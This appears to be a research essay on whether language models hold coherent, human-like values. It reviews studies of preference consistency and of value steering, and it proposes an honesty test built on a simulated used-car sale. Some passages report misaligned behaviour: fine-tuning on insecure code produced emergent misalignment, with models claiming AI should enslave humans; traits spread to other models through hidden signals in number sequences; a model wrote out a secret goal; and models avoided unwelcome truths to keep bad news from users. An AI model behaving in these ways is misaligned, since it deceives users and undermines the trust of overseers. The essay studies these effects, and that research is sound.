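Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, but real values should also cover variations on those choices. Suppose a model prefers a city cleaning up its river to some unrelated outcome. It should normally prefer the cleanup at least as strongly if the water also becomes safe to drink.

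They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote better and worse versions of each to make seven-step ladders. They kept 100 ladders whose order a separate model, GPT-5.5, could reliably recover. The models being tested then chose between each step and each of the same 30 outside outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison only if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell from one step to the next. The table shows how often three models passed.

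| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a model fails if its rate falls from 50 to 48 per cent at just one step. Seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so the models clearly track much of what makes an outcome better. But the test can also be too easy, since a model that chooses the ladder outcome every time passes without distinguishing between the steps.

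The two studies are compatible. A model can have few cycles among the outcomes on a list and still treat slightly different outcomes inconsistently. The second result matters more for the inference, because it concerns whether findings from tested cases extend to similar ones. Reasoning helped all three models, so a value that seems unstable in quick answers may be steadier when a model reasons first.

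### From preferences to acts

A model's ranking of outcomes might be perfectly consistent and still affect only its answers to questions about rankings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The rankings covered countries, religions, animal species and policies, and correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices that the researchers had set aside.

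The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. They varied whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low and, for comparison, also varied other parts of the prompt. A panel of three models judged the texts without seeing the promise of funding.

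| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The models could write better when the prompt asked for it, but a preferred outcome had no clear effect. The interval for the 51.2 per cent runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so any average benefit was small. The study had no human participants, and we do not know whether someone who favours a policy would translate a text better to get it funded. The models' texts did become worse when the prize supported a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so an aversion to harm may affect the quality of a model's work even if its ranking of countries does not.

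Preferences may affect which task a model chooses more than how well it does the task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. The models had stable preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. They tended to avoid tedious work. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even if that answer would help the user. A model could therefore keep bad news from people without lying, by choosing a different question, and a questionnaire about lying would not detect this.

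### Changing one value at a time

If values in a model form a system, changing one should affect others. Arora and colleagues tested this on 15 values and eight open-weight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters in a study published in May 2026. They used existing collections of paired answers, where people or models had marked one answer in each pair as better. For each value, they selected pairs in which only one answer expressed it, and trained the models to prefer that answer. The models then responded to 6,360 prompts on political issues, and another model listed the values in each response.

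Inducing honesty in the models also increased respect, transparency and fairness. Justice increased fairness, and creativity increased innovation. All 15 values made the models more validating towards users. On a test with 500 harmful requests, values such as empathy and honesty made the models refuse more often, while deception and violence made them refuse less often. Creativity lowered the refusal rate even more. Few people would expect encouraging someone's creativity to make them more willing to help with a crime, so human intuition is a poor guide to at least some of these links.

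Honesty and respect may also go together because the honest answers in the training data were respectful. Another limitation is that the main results come from models that received both the training and an instruction to express the value. With neither, the instruction-tuned Mistral model expressed the target value in an average of 2.8 per cent of its responses. Training alone raised this to 4.5 per cent, an instruction alone to 42.9 per cent, and both together to 48.8 per cent, so most of the change came from the instruction. The study shows that instructing a model to express one value can change other parts of its behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that training changed a connected system of values.

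### Characters whose traits come together

The best argument for inferring human-like values from human-like moral talk does not require a human-like process. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. To predict the next line of a story, a model has to represent what each character believes and wants, so training on human text teaches it to simulate many kinds of people. Further training then selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. People's traits tend to be correlated in the training text, so the Assistant's words should be evidence about how it will act.

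If this is right, the dissociations in reading are much weaker evidence against human-like values. An author can write a convincing burglar without having a burglar's habits. A model could likewise produce a consistently honest character even if it computes each word in a way no person does.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw but no warning to the user. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In 20 per cent of its answers, the model gave dangerous advice, said that AI should enslave humans or was otherwise harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues call this spread of harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

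The controls support the idea of a character. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. A programmer who secretly adds flaws is probably malicious, while one who supplies them for a class is being helpful. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about its author, not just on the code itself.

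Evidence also comes from a study of GPT-4o, described by Marks and colleagues, that found an internal feature active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made misaligned behaviour more common, and suppressing it made such behaviour less common.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether a model's preferences appear outside its role as an assistant. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message instead of replying to it. The message said that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, a probability puzzle for heads and a script for poisoning a city's water for tails. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before assistant training, the model typically gave the two results about equal probability across many such examples. The preference had therefore spread to a setting that the assistant training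 probably did not cover.

Even on this account, the character does not have to be an ordinary person. Researchers once started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. If models draw on fiction as well as real people, their traits may appear in the same combinations as in stories.

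The results in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also suggest that fine-tuning produced something less settled than a character. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still harmless, and harmful ones became more common when the answer had to look like code, a change that would not make a malicious person more malicious. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. Narrow training seems to change many tendencies at once, by amounts that depend partly on how closely a new question resembles the training examples.

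### Imitation by other means

Traits can also spread in ways that have little to do with what a text implies about its author. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment that began with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. This misaligned model produced number sequences, and the researchers removed any containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. The second model may still have ended up playing a malicious character, but no reader could have predicted this from what the numbers implied about their author, because nothing in them showed that their source was malicious.

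A consistent character can also hide an aim that the character doesn't have. Marks and colleagues consider a model with a simple mechanism that chooses whichever character keeps the user talking. Each conversation might seem to be with a sincere person who has stable values, and none of the characters would want to hold the user's attention. But the values would differ between users because the mechanism would choose different characters for them.

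Some behaviour doesn't fit any character well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that such behaviour comes from the author's limits rather than from the character, much as a novelist who knows little chemistry might write a chemist who makes mistakes. This is plausible, but it makes their account harder to refute, because they can attribute many failures to act like a person to the author. Someone trying to predict a harmful act also has little reason to care whether the character intended it or the author got the character wrong. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

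I think the character account gives good reason to expect some of a model's values to carry over to new situations. But we can't infer from it how far any particular value will carry over, so researchers have to test each one.

### A test for honesty

Honesty is a good value to test because researchers can check what a model says against what it appears to know. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Researchers should therefore start by asking the model neutral questions about each fact, in several wordings, and keep only the facts on which it answers consistently.

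A single model has only one average score for stated honesty, so testing whether stated honesty predicts conduct requires perhaps 20 models, or versions of a model, that differ in honesty, along with several hundred people. The models and people all answer the same questionnaire about lying, with reworded questions, answer options shown in both orders, and a neutral choice.

They then sell a used car in a simulated conversation. Their notes say that the brakes are faulty, and the buyer asks about the brakes. Researchers change one detail at a time:

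| Change | Likely effect on people | Possible effect on a model that follows surface cues |
|---|---|---|
| The seller earns a bonus for a sale | More lies | More lies |
| The bonus is larger | At least as many lies | More or fewer lies |
| The seller fills in a form instead of writing a sentence | None | More or fewer lies |
| The word "honesty" appears in the company's postal address | None | Fewer lies |

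These effects are guesses, and the researchers should first check them on people. The last two rows are especially important because a model that reacts to every change can match people wherever they show an effect. Showing that a change has no effect takes a lot of data. If about 30 per cent of answers are lies and each version of the conversation gets 1,000 independent answers, the 95 per cent interval for a difference is about 4 percentage points either way. A measured difference of zero would then rule out a true difference of 5 points but not one of 2.

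*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests another control. It told models that people treat two equally valuable currencies differently, but one version gave an uninformative example, that people prefer 28 units of one currency to 26 of the other. In the car test, the instructions could say that the company's sellers are honest and give as evidence that they tell customers the correct time. This is almost no evidence that they would be honest when they could gain by lying. If these instructions make a model more honest but have no such effect on people, the model is probably reacting to the wording.

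The next stage uses situations that played no part in designing the test. Participants might report a failed software check, admit a mistake in a summary or give feedback on a weak poem. In one task, they should also be able to choose which question to answer, in case they avoid unwelcome truths without lying. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such studies in advance, so the researchers should publish their predictions before collecting these results. They can use the questionnaire and the car sales to predict how often each participant will be dishonest, then calculate how much the predictions improve on guessing the average for everyone:

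improvement = 1 − (average error of the predictions / average error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average misses by 10 percentage points and the predictions miss by 4, the predictions reduce the error by 60 per cent. The same calculation for people gives a standard for judging models. If the error fell by 30 per cent for people and not at all for models, the fourth step of the inference would fail for honesty, however similar their questionnaire answers were.

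Researchers can also look for an internal cause. They would subtract the model's average vector during dishonest statements in the car sales from its average during honest ones, and use the difference as a direction for honesty. This direction should distinguish lies from true statements in the new situations. Adding it to the model's vectors should also make lies rarer in those situations without changing the answers to neutral factual questions. A random direction of the same length should neither distinguish lies nor make them rarer. Some of the honest answers should be blunt or unwelcome, to check that the direction doesn't only represent a polite or cautious tone.

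*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows that such an intervention can work. Training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adding an honesty direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4 per cent and reduced the rate of misaligned answers to other questions from 40.7 to 24.2 per cent. Honesty and other good conduct therefore seem to partly share an internal cause in this model, but more than half of the misaligned answers remained.

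A model might react to the form or the postal address, unlike people, and still behave as predicted in the new situations. Its honesty would then work differently from a person's, but users could rely on it within the range of situations tested. It would be more worrying if a model matched people in every version of the car sale and then lied about the failed software check, because its human-like answers would have led users to trust it where they shouldn't.
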